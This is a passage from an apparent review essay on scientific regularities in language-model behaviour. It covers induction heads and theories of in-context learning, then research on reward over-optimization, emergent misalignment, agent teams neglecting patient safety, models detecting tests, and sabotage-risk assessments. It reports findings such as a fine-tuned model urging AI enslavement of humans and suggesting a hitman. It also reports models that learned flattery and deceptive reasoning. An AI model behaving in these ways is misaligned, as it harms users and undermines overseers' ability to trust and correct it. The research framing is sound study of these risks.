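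In 2023 Jason Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in the prompt, marking every positive review "negative". Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers, but the largest followed the reversed labels, and their accuracy against the true labels fell well below half. The finding that labels hardly matter therefore holds only for some models and tasks. Larger models were also better at overriding what they had learned in pretraining here, but worse at it on several tasks in the inverse scaling contest, so neither trend holds for model size in general.

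### How an induction head works

The best-known mechanism for in-context learning is the induction head, a type of attention head. An attention head is a component of a Transformer that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It compares a "query" computed at the current position with a "key" at each earlier position, and takes most of its information from the positions that match best.

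Suppose that the text so far is A B C A. Two heads in different layers work together to predict B:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of B now also contains the information that A came before, and the position of C that B came before.
2. At the second A, the induction head in a later layer looks for a position whose preceding token was A. The best match is the position of B.
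3. The induction head copies the token it finds there, which raises the probability that the model will output B next.

The procedure works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore identifies induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens. In small models without multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the other main component of a Transformer layer, the researchers could work out the mechanism directly from the weights. For these models, the explanation has no gap of the kind that Machamer and colleagues describe.

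Observing model behavior helped researchers find induction heads. Holtzman and colleagues trace the discovery to the observation that Transformers copy names and phrases from their context. This led researchers to look for heads that copy, and that search led them to induction heads.

### The evidence from training and intervention

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 Transformers during training and measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. A model that uses its context well should have a lower loss on the later token.

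In every model with more than one layer, the difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither the jump nor induction heads, as expected if the mechanism needs heads in two layers.

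The changes in individual predictions are also consistent with induction heads. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing "Dursleys" where the name recurs, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", which is the mistake an induction head should cause.

Two interventions tested whether induction heads caused in-context learning. Olsson's team changed the architecture so that the key at each position could include information about the previous token, which made a single layer enough for an induction head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The team also removed individual heads from trained models. In small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

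The evidence for large models was weaker. Olsson's team did not remove heads from the largest ones, and had only about 15 training snapshots of each, so changes that happened at different times could appear simultaneous. They also suggested another explanation for the timing. Models may learn at that point to combine heads in different layers, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible.

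They did find heads in a 40-layer model that copied random sequences and also did something more abstract. One matched words across English, French and German. Another helped label pairs such as "June grape" by kind, and directed about 65 percent of its attention to earlier pairs of the same kind. These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than copy, but they are too few to show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

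### Which heads matter

Meanwhile, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd et al., 2023) had identified another candidate, a set of heads whose combined output represents the task. Adding this output, called a function vector, to a model's computation can make the model do the task even when the prompt has no useful examples. In GPT-J, some of the heads with large effects did not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

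Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score how much each head contributed to a function vector, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, inserted the head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered.

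They then removed heads and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy much more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. Some heads scored highly on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test without removing the top heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads did.

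Olsson and colleagues seem to contradict this because they measured something else, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. The two groups had used one name for two quantities, as had the laboratories that counted parameters differently. There was a hint of this in Olsson and colleagues' results, where their measure barely changed with model size although larger models gain more from examples.

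Induction heads may still matter during training. In the Pythia models, which come with snapshots from training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first worked as induction heads, and none did the reverse. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that models learn induction first because it is simpler, then build the function-vector mechanism from it. But they note that some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. A direct test would be to remove induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

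### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that a model can also lose the ability to learn in context. They trained small Transformers on sequences of handwritten characters, each followed by a label except the last, which the model had to label. During training, the model could either copy the label from a matching character earlier in the sequence or memorize the label for each character.

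Singh and colleagues tested which it did by giving it sequences with randomly reassigned labels, so that only the context could help it predict the right one. Accuracy on these sequences rose well above the 50 percent expected from guessing, then declined, even though the training loss kept falling. Singh's team trained for up to 50 million steps, whereas an earlier experiment with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000, before accuracy peaked.

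Deeper networks lost the ability about as fast. More kinds of character slowed the loss, and penalizing large weights seemed to prevent it. The experiment shows that a mechanism found at one point in training may be gone by the end, even when the loss curve shows no sign of the change. It doesn't show that commercial models lose in-context learning, since their training text is far more varied than 1,600 characters with fixed labels.

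### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

A different kind of explanation ignores the heads and asks what a model with limited information ought to do. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. On this view, a model has learned in pretraining how common various tasks are, and the examples show which one the user has in mind. Bayes' rule gives

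*p*(task | examples) ∝ *p*(task) × *p*(example 1 | task) × *p*(example 2 | task) × …

Suppose the right task starts with a probability of 1 percent. Each example has a probability of 50 percent if that is the task and 10 percent otherwise, so each example multiplies the odds that it is the right task by five.

| Examples | Probability of the right task | Probability of the right next answer |
|---|---|---|
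| 0 | 1% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 56% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.49 |

The result is an S-shaped curve. In 2024 Aryaman Arora and colleagues took a formula of this kind, added a constant for how much a model learns from each example, and fitted it to the probability that language models assign to the right answer. The formula matched the data at least as well as power laws and other standard curves.

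GPT-3's sensitivity to the order of the examples is a problem for the strict version of the theory. An exact Bayesian who treats the examples as independent would ignore their order, because multiplying their likelihoods gives the same product in any order. Like the timing in Cummins's multipliers, this sensitivity is an incidental effect that helps to reveal the method.

The findings about labels test the theory less severely, because it can explain either result until someone estimates the model's prior independently. If labels hardly matter, a Bayesian can say that the format and subject of the examples were enough to identify the task. If reversed labels change the answers, a Bayesian can say that the evidence outweighed the prior.

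### Predicting when a model memorizes

In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues reported that Transformers trained on few tasks memorize those tasks, while ones trained on many can also handle new tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict which will happen. In one experiment, each training sequence was a series of balls drawn from one of *D* urns, and a small Transformer had to predict the next color. A memorizing predictor infers which of the known urns the balls come from, while a generalizing predictor uses only the colors drawn so far. If there are 8 possible colors and 4 of the first 10 balls are red, the generalizing predictor gives a probability of (4 + 1)/(10 + 8), or about 0.28, that the next ball is red.

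Wurgaft and colleagues treat the trained model as a weighted mixture of the two. After *N* training steps, the weights follow from

log odds of memorizing = *γN*¹⁻ᵃ × (advantage in loss) − (extra complexity)

Memorizing always predicts the training data at least as well as generalizing, but a list of urns is more complex than one simple rule. At first the complexity penalty outweighs the difference in loss, so the model generalizes. As training continues, memorizing's lower loss counts for more, and eventually the model memorizes.

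They estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data, and fitted three constants to the outputs of trained models. In linear regression, another of their three settings, the formula accounted for an average of 97 percent of the variation in the models' predictions. It also predicted that the time before a model memorizes should grow faster than the number of tasks. This held, although the last two measured points deviated from the predicted curve. The results cover small models in settings where two predictors describe almost all of the models' behavior.

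Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, removed the fitted constants. They used the urn set-up, with topics in place of urns and words in place of colors. With *D* topics and *K* words, a model that learns the topics has to estimate about *DK* probabilities. Its average loss then exceeds the lowest possible by about

*DK*/(2 × number of training tokens)

so the model needs more than *DK* tokens before it can specialize in the training topics. The general rule has only about *K*² parameters, however many topics there are. If there are many topics, a model will therefore learn the rule first. With 512 topics and 32 words, specialization should begin at around 16,000 tokens, and doubling the topics should double that number without delaying the rule.

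One-layer Transformers did both at the predicted scales. The theory also predicts that the general rule's excess loss on a new topic after *t* tokens is about (*K* − 1)/(2*t*) once *t* is much larger than *K*, so doubling the context halves it.

Researchers disagree about what happens when a model is trained on very many tasks. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a model will always specialize as its training data grow, unless something limits its size or training. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, hypothesize that their models would never memorize above about 7,000 tasks. They extrapolated this figure from how long models trained on fewer tasks kept generalizing. The disagreement may come partly from different set-ups, since Gibson's team varied training time and Cagnetta and Christensen varied the number of documents.

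In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) offer an explanation that does not mention circuits. They studied kernel machines, which make predictions with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs and so cannot develop attention heads. Each prompt contained pairs (*x*, *y*) related by a hidden linear rule, and the machine had to predict *y* for a new *x*.

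As the training data grew, the models learned simple terms of the memorizing solution before complicated ones. They first applied the average training task to every prompt. They next learned a term that multiplies each *y* by its *x*, adds up the results and applies the sum to the new *x*, which comes close to fitting the hidden rule from the examples. A model at this stage generalizes because it has not yet learned the remaining terms, which depend on accidental features of the training tasks and complete the memorizing solution.

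If memorizing depends on accidental features, as this theory holds, then removing those features should delay it. The number of tasks alone would not suggest this prediction. Turnbull and Simon tested it by training 12-layer Transformers on sets of 256 tasks, some of which they had adjusted to remove one such feature, kurtosis. Kurtosis measures how often extreme values occur. The models trained on the adjusted sets generalized throughout training. When Turnbull and Simon only reduced the kurtosis, memorizing began later than usual. The theory so far covers only linear rules with normally distributed inputs, but its prediction held for a kind of model it was not derived for.

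### How the patterns grade

| Regularity | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More examples improve performance | 3 | It holds when experimenters add examples, across many models and tasks. The exact curve needs refitting. |
| The order of examples matters | 3 | It held when experimenters changed only the order, in models of several sizes. |
| A particular order is best | 1 | The best order for one model often fails for another. |
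| Correct labels hardly matter | 1 | It failed for larger models and some tasks. |
| Induction heads cause the early improvement at predicting later tokens | 4 in small models without MLPs, 2 in large ones | Researchers derived it from the weights of small models. In large ones they mostly observed that the changes coincide. |
| Models generalize first and memorize later | 4 in artificial settings | Two theories derive it and predict the effects of interventions. Nobody has shown it for commercial models. |

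The first three rows rest mainly on models from 2020 to 2023, so newer models may be less sensitive to order.

The mechanisms and the curves give each other only limited support. An induction head searches the context for similar cases, and a longer context contains more of them, so the mechanism implies that more context helps, but not how fast performance improves. Turnbull and Simon's kernel machines generalized and then began to memorize without any attention heads, so the same sequence in a Transformer is not evidence for a particular kind of head.

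One way to connect them would be to fit the Bayesian curve to a language model before and after removing its function-vector heads. If those heads identify the task from the examples, removing them should reduce how much the model learns from each example but leave the task's starting probability about the same. If both constants changed together, the curve's terms would probably not correspond to separate parts of the mechanism.

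## Regularities in misaligned behavior

Alignment researchers want to predict harmful behavior, which is often rare and hard to score. This makes it harder to study than learning from examples in a prompt, but some of it still follows regular patterns.

### Over-optimizing a learned reward

Developers can't have a person judge every answer that a model gives during reinforcement learning, so they ask people which of two answers is better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgments. The main model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. But a reward model only approximates human judgment. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length even when more length no longer helps. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

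Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much optimizing against a proxy reward model affects the true reward. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true or "gold" reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, and recorded how the gold reward changed as they optimized against a proxy.

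The simplest way to optimize is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the selected answers with what the model would have written without any selection:

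*d* = √(log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

With one answer there is no selection and *d* is 0. A thousand answers give a *d* of 2.4, and 60,000 give 3.2. The gold reward, measured from its starting level, followed the formula

*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

The constant *a* sets how fast the reward rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly over-optimization pulls it down. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the reward peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5 and falls back to zero at *d* = 10. Reaching *d* = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to a single question, so nobody would see the decline. If *b* is 0.2 instead, the peak moves to *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers.

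Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, and it held when they extended the experiment to 60,000. The two constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict from that size how high the gold reward would get. Reinforcement learning needed a slightly different formula, with *b* log *d* in place of *bd*.

Later work has confirmed the general shape more firmly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in *d*, as in the best-of-*n* formula, fitted about as well.

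The decline is also not inevitable. A proxy that scores every answer exactly two points too high still ranks them correctly, so selecting by it does no harm, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction as optimization increases or reverses direction exactly once. Which happens depends on how the proxy misjudges the answers that optimization favors.

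Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived part of the curve. Suppose that the quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. The best of *n* answers is then about *σ*√(2 log *n*) better than the average one. Since *d*² is close to log *n* when *n* is large, the gain is roughly proportional to *d*, which is the first term of Gao's formula. The number of human comparisons, *M*, sets a second limit. These comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, so nobody can use them to find anything better than the best of those. The gain is therefore at most

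*σ*√(2 × min{*d*², log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *p* is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

They tested the second limit with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (*M*). The best attainable reward rose in line with √log *M*. This fitted far better than *M* or √*M*, though log *M* did about as well for the smallest proxy. Over that range √log *M* grows by only 40 percent, so the reward improves slowly as more comparisons are collected. The derivation explains the rise and a ceiling, but not the fall.

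In these laboratory settings, the rise and fall of the gold reward is an invariant generalization, the third of the four grades, because the experimenters themselves varied the amount of optimization, the proxy's size and the data. The rise has also begun to meet the fourth grade. But all of these experiments used a model in place of people, so they leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues also warn that the formulas may fail once models can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

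### Emergent misalignment

People expected over-optimization because of Goodhart's law, but they had no rule that predicted emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow harmful task.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they had first reported in February 2025. It said that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. On eight selected questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the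 original GPT-4o. When GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned, the rate was about 50 percent. On a broader set of 48 questions chosen in advance, only 6 percent of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned.

Three controls narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user in each example asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. This did not produce similar misalignment either, so Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on the intent the training examples imply.

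*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* describes its findings as "surprising even to researchers in the field". Other groups soon produced the same effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other data, in models from several families, some with as few as half a billion parameters. The effect is therefore reproducible, at least in its general form.

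The details have been less stable. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination. Their score is the increase in bad behavior after training, divided by the largest increase possible. A model that deceived 60 percent of the time before training and 80 percent afterwards scores 0.5, because its rate rose by 20 of a possible 40 points. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Earlier studies had mostly found more misalignment in larger models, but these eight showed no clear relation to size.

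They also found that when two fine-tuned models gave the same share of misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, they still differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviors in 68 percent of cases. Training on insecure code, the original dataset, produced an average rate of zero on those questions across the eight models, but it made the models more discriminatory. Each combination of model and data had only one training run, so some of these differences may come from the random seed.

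*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. When the lengths were matched, the models could be repeatedly misaligned and realigned.

One of the two main explanations is that a model already contains something like a set of personas, and harmful examples strengthen a bad one that then appears everywhere. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a persona in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful training. He had the model read identical answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. He then fine-tuned the model while removing this difference from its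 activity. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the reckless-cautious difference to the original model's activity, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

These interventions are strong evidence that the pattern matters in this model. But removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the removal may have blocked more than a persona. Betley's most informative control result did not replicate in this model, where insecure code led to 1.8 to 5.2 percent misaligned answers and the same code presented as teaching material led to 4.5 to 8.0 percent.

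*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) rejects the persona explanation and argues that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from training data. Li, Dai and colleagues measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the harmful training data in the original model's internal activity. After the harmful training, closer prompts drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the misalignment. Removing a supposedly general "misalignment direction", taken from a model trained on insecure code, made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned.

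The correlation is less predictive than it looks, because Li's team averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the network layer with the best result. But the pattern appeared in many layers, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activity before the harmful training could predict alignment scores after it. If someone fixed the layer in advance and the correlation held for new models, it would be a predictive regularity, the second grade.

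The two explanations may be compatible. The misalignment could come from a pre-existing pattern, while similarity to the training data determines which prompts activate that pattern. Domingues and colleagues observe that nobody can yet test the explanations against each other, because each is based on different models and data. Running Nadaf's intervention on Li's models would be a start. For now, the vague claim that narrow harmful training can cause broad misalignment reaches the third grade, while any particular rate of misalignment only summarizes past cases.

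### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that reliably pursues a wrong goal is dangerous in a different way from one that makes a different mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure to expect from more capable models. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence here means variance's share of the total error.

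| Answers when asked repeatedly | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 10, half 16 | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Half 7, half 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues adapted this formula to multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. They usually sampled at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error on questions where they reasoned for longer. Such questions tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were again less consistent.

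That comparison controls for question difficulty, but length may still be only a symptom of confusion, as it may have been when Gema and colleagues sorted answers by length. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell. Answer length helps predict incoherence without causing it, as a barometer reading does with a storm in Woodward's example. The pattern ranks only as a predictive regularity for these models.

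As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, although Hägele and colleagues call the second trend "noisy". They conclude that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

This conclusion goes well beyond the measurements. Error-incoherence is a share of all errors, so a rare but consistent harmful tendency could barely affect it and still matter most, much as a rare behavior barely affects the average loss. The measure is also based on answers rather than goals, so if a model pursued one bad goal by a different route each time, its varied actions could count as incoherence.

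### Teams of agents

Developers increasingly have several copies of a model work together as agents with different roles. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes one team in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. They had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so even a program that treated 27 of them and no one else would cost $1,445 per patient.

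Teams of agents usually gave up more than a single agent running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and the others ranged from 12 to 17. The models' ranking on the first task was therefore a poor predictor of their ranking on the second.

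Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a concept from social psychology. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening.

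To look for something similar in agents, Srinivasan's team used a language model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams, averaged over the models. Among runs that matched on these three steps, the gap was 4 points, so the steps statistically account for 84 percent of the original gap. The steps explained the gap less well on the news task, where they consistently accounted for part of it only with Opus 4.7.

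This analysis is correlational, so whatever made some agents test the program may also have made them more cautious. Changing the teams gave stronger evidence. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average, and also having the manager write a safety document raised it by 32. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The concept from psychology was useful because it suggested which change to try.

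People and models may fail to act for different reasons, even if the behavior goes by the same name. People in a group may hesitate because others could act or share the blame. The coders may have just followed instructions that covered only their own part. An experimenter could test between these explanations by keeping a coder's instructions the same and changing only how many colleagues it knows about. If responsibility diffuses as it does among people, the coder should check the program less as the number of colleagues grows.

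The study confirms a gap that a team with some of the same members reported earlier in 2026, and all five models it tested came from Anthropic. The direction of the gap therefore reaches the third grade only for Claude models on tasks like these, and the size of the gap does not get past the first grade.

### Models that change every few months

Researchers who study language models often have to establish an effect again before building on it, because the models they test are soon replaced. By the time *Aligning AI Teams* appeared, Anthropic had already released newer models than those it tested. Much of the other evidence comes from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, which are older still. Biologists can add this year's results to those of 1915 because they still study the same species of fruit fly.

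A science can study objects that change. Influenza viruses change from year to year, but virologists know which of their surface proteins change and can measure by how much. Hitchcock and Woodward advise turning whatever differs between cases into a variable of the rule, as Gao and colleagues did with the size of the proxy reward model. Nobody has done this for emergent misalignment, and tests by Domingues and colleagues show why it is needed. The two newest models were the least affected. Their developers may have found a better way to train them, but Domingues and colleagues suspect that one of the two hardly changed because their fine-tuning method reached too little of its unusual architecture. These explanations lead to opposite predictions about what a more thorough method would do.

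### Models that react to being studied

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people, unlike quarks, may change in response to how they are classified. He called the result a looping effect. His main example was multiple personality. When psychiatrists began to diagnose it more often in the 1970s, patients typically had two or three personalities. Patients and therapists learned what to expect, and within about a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists then had to revise their description of the disorder, which gave later patients a new description to fit.

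One way language models can change in response to research is by recognizing a test during a conversation and behaving differently. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. This shows that a model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it uses this information unprompted.

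The other way is through training data. A paper can't change a model whose weights were fixed before it was published, but the model's successor may train on the paper, the test questions and the discussion of both. Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by training models on invented documents which stated that Claude often exploits flaws in its reward. The documents contained no examples to copy, yet the models became more likely to flatter users and to reason deceptively. Documents stating that Claude never exploits such flaws either had no effect or made these behaviors less likely. The usual further training removed the most serious changes.

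This makes it harder to interpret a trend across models. Domingues and colleagues took their test questions from established benchmarks and could not rule out that the models had seen them in pretraining. A newer model might do well because it is better aligned or because it has learned what a good answer to a well-known test looks like.

Still, researchers are better placed than the psychiatrists Hacking wrote about, who can't raise the same patient twice, once with and once without books about multiple personality. With enough compute, researchers can train the same model with and without documents about its own behavior, as Hu's team did on a small scale, and measure the looping effect. The effect would then be another variable in the rule.

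### What this means for a safety claim

Developers already have to make claims about how their models will behave. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, notes in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic extended this assessment to future models within a stated scope. Extending it this way requires a regularity of at least the second grade, one that has held for new models.

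Anthropic later concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR assessed this conclusion in October 2026, in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the conclusion was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

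A developer can argue that a model could not cause a catastrophe or that it would not. The first argument can draw on tests of ability and on benchmark-score forecasts, which have reached the second grade. The second requires knowing how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tried, and the regularities in misaligned behavior are little help with that. For example, a developer could use the distance that Li and colleagues measured only if it already knew which training data were harmful. Without a better theory, developers have to argue from limited ability, and that argument weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic's assessment covered the models it had by July 15, 2026, before it released Claude Opus 5.

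## What a theory of model behavior would have to do, and whether one is possible

The theory that developers lack would have to be a connected set of assumptions from which researchers could derive many regularities and work out where each should fail. A law, such as a scaling law, covers only one relationship, and a mechanism, such as the induction head, explains only one phenomenon. Newton's mechanics is a theory because it explains Kepler's third law as well as tides, falling stones and the wobble of the earth's axis.

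### Standards for judging a theory

In *The Essential Tension* (1977), Kuhn listed five things that scientists look for in a theory. Biderman and colleagues split one of them, consistency, into two and propose the resulting six as standards for a science of AI. They think most AI research is too far from producing theories to be judged this way yet. But a few explanations are developed enough to judge. The table applies the standards to the idea that in-context learning is Bayesian inference.

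| Standard | Meaning | The Bayesian account |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical accuracy | Its predictions are correct. | It fits how performance improves with more examples, but not the effect of their order. |
| Internal consistency | Its assumptions do not contradict one another. | It meets this standard, since it follows from Bayes' rule. |
| External consistency | It agrees with other accepted theories. | This is hard to judge, because the field has few accepted theories. |
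| Scope | It covers more than it was designed for. | Researchers extended it to predict when a model memorizes, but so far only in small models. |
| Simplicity | It needs few independent assumptions. | It has one central rule, but also fitted constants. |
| Fruitfulness | It leads to new phenomena or relationships. | It correctly predicted that the time before a model memorizes grows faster than the number of tasks. |

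These standards can conflict. Kuhn pointed out that Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, and that it clashed with the physics of the time. But it explained more simply why planets sometimes seem to move backward. Astronomers who accepted the same standards could still choose different theories because they weighted the standards differently. Likewise, a physicist might prefer a simple theory that is right about models' average behavior, while a safety researcher would prefer a clumsy one that is right about rare harmful behavior.

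### Predicting, intervening and designing

Nobody can score a theory the way they score a model on a benchmark. Biderman and colleagues therefore name three abilities that would show progress toward one:

1. *Predict.* Researchers forecast a property of a model from its training set-up, before the run ends and ideally before it begins.
2. *Intervene.* They notice during training that a model is developing badly, and they redirect it.
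3. *Design.* They decide in advance which properties they want, and build a training procedure that reliably produces them.

Researchers have made some progress in predicting what text models memorize. Before running any experiments, one team predicted that models would be more likely to memorize text they saw late in training. The team's first tests found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods found one. Researchers still have to train a large model to find out which particular passages it will memorize.

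As an example of intervention, Biderman and colleagues cite a group that noticed language models suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax. The group changed when this happened and confirmed that the representation leads to a later jump in grammatical ability.

Developers have barely begun to design model behavior to a specification. For example, no known training method makes an image generator's output match US labor statistics on the share of women in each profession. Matching the training images to those statistics is not enough. When DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts.

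Biderman and colleagues call these abilities necessary but not sufficient signs of understanding. They are not sufficient because someone could predict by fitting a curve, or find a good training recipe by trying thousands, without knowing why either works. Calling them necessary is too strong for science in general, since Newton's theory gave nobody a way to move a planet. It is more reasonable here, because researchers can change almost everything about how they train a model, and a theory of training that suggested no useful change would be suspicious.

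### Learning mechanics

The most ambitious current proposal for a theory is the learning mechanics of Simon and colleagues. Mechanics describes how forces move objects through space. Training similarly moves a model through the space of possible weights, with the slope of the loss in the role of the force. They give five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

1. *Solvable cases.* Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. A deep linear network, for example, has many layers but can only compute a linear function of its input. It learns the strongest patterns in its data first, much as realistic networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones.
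2. *Limits.* Networks become easier to describe as their layers grow infinitely wide, as a gas does when one imagines infinitely many molecules. Depending on the scale of the last layer, such a network either barely changes its internal features during training or learns new ones.
3. *Empirical laws.* Some quantities that summarize a whole network follow simple rules. Scaling laws are the best-known example.
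4. *Hyperparameters.* These are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. A rule derived from the infinite-width limit lets developers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much larger one.
5. *Universal behavior.* Different systems often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

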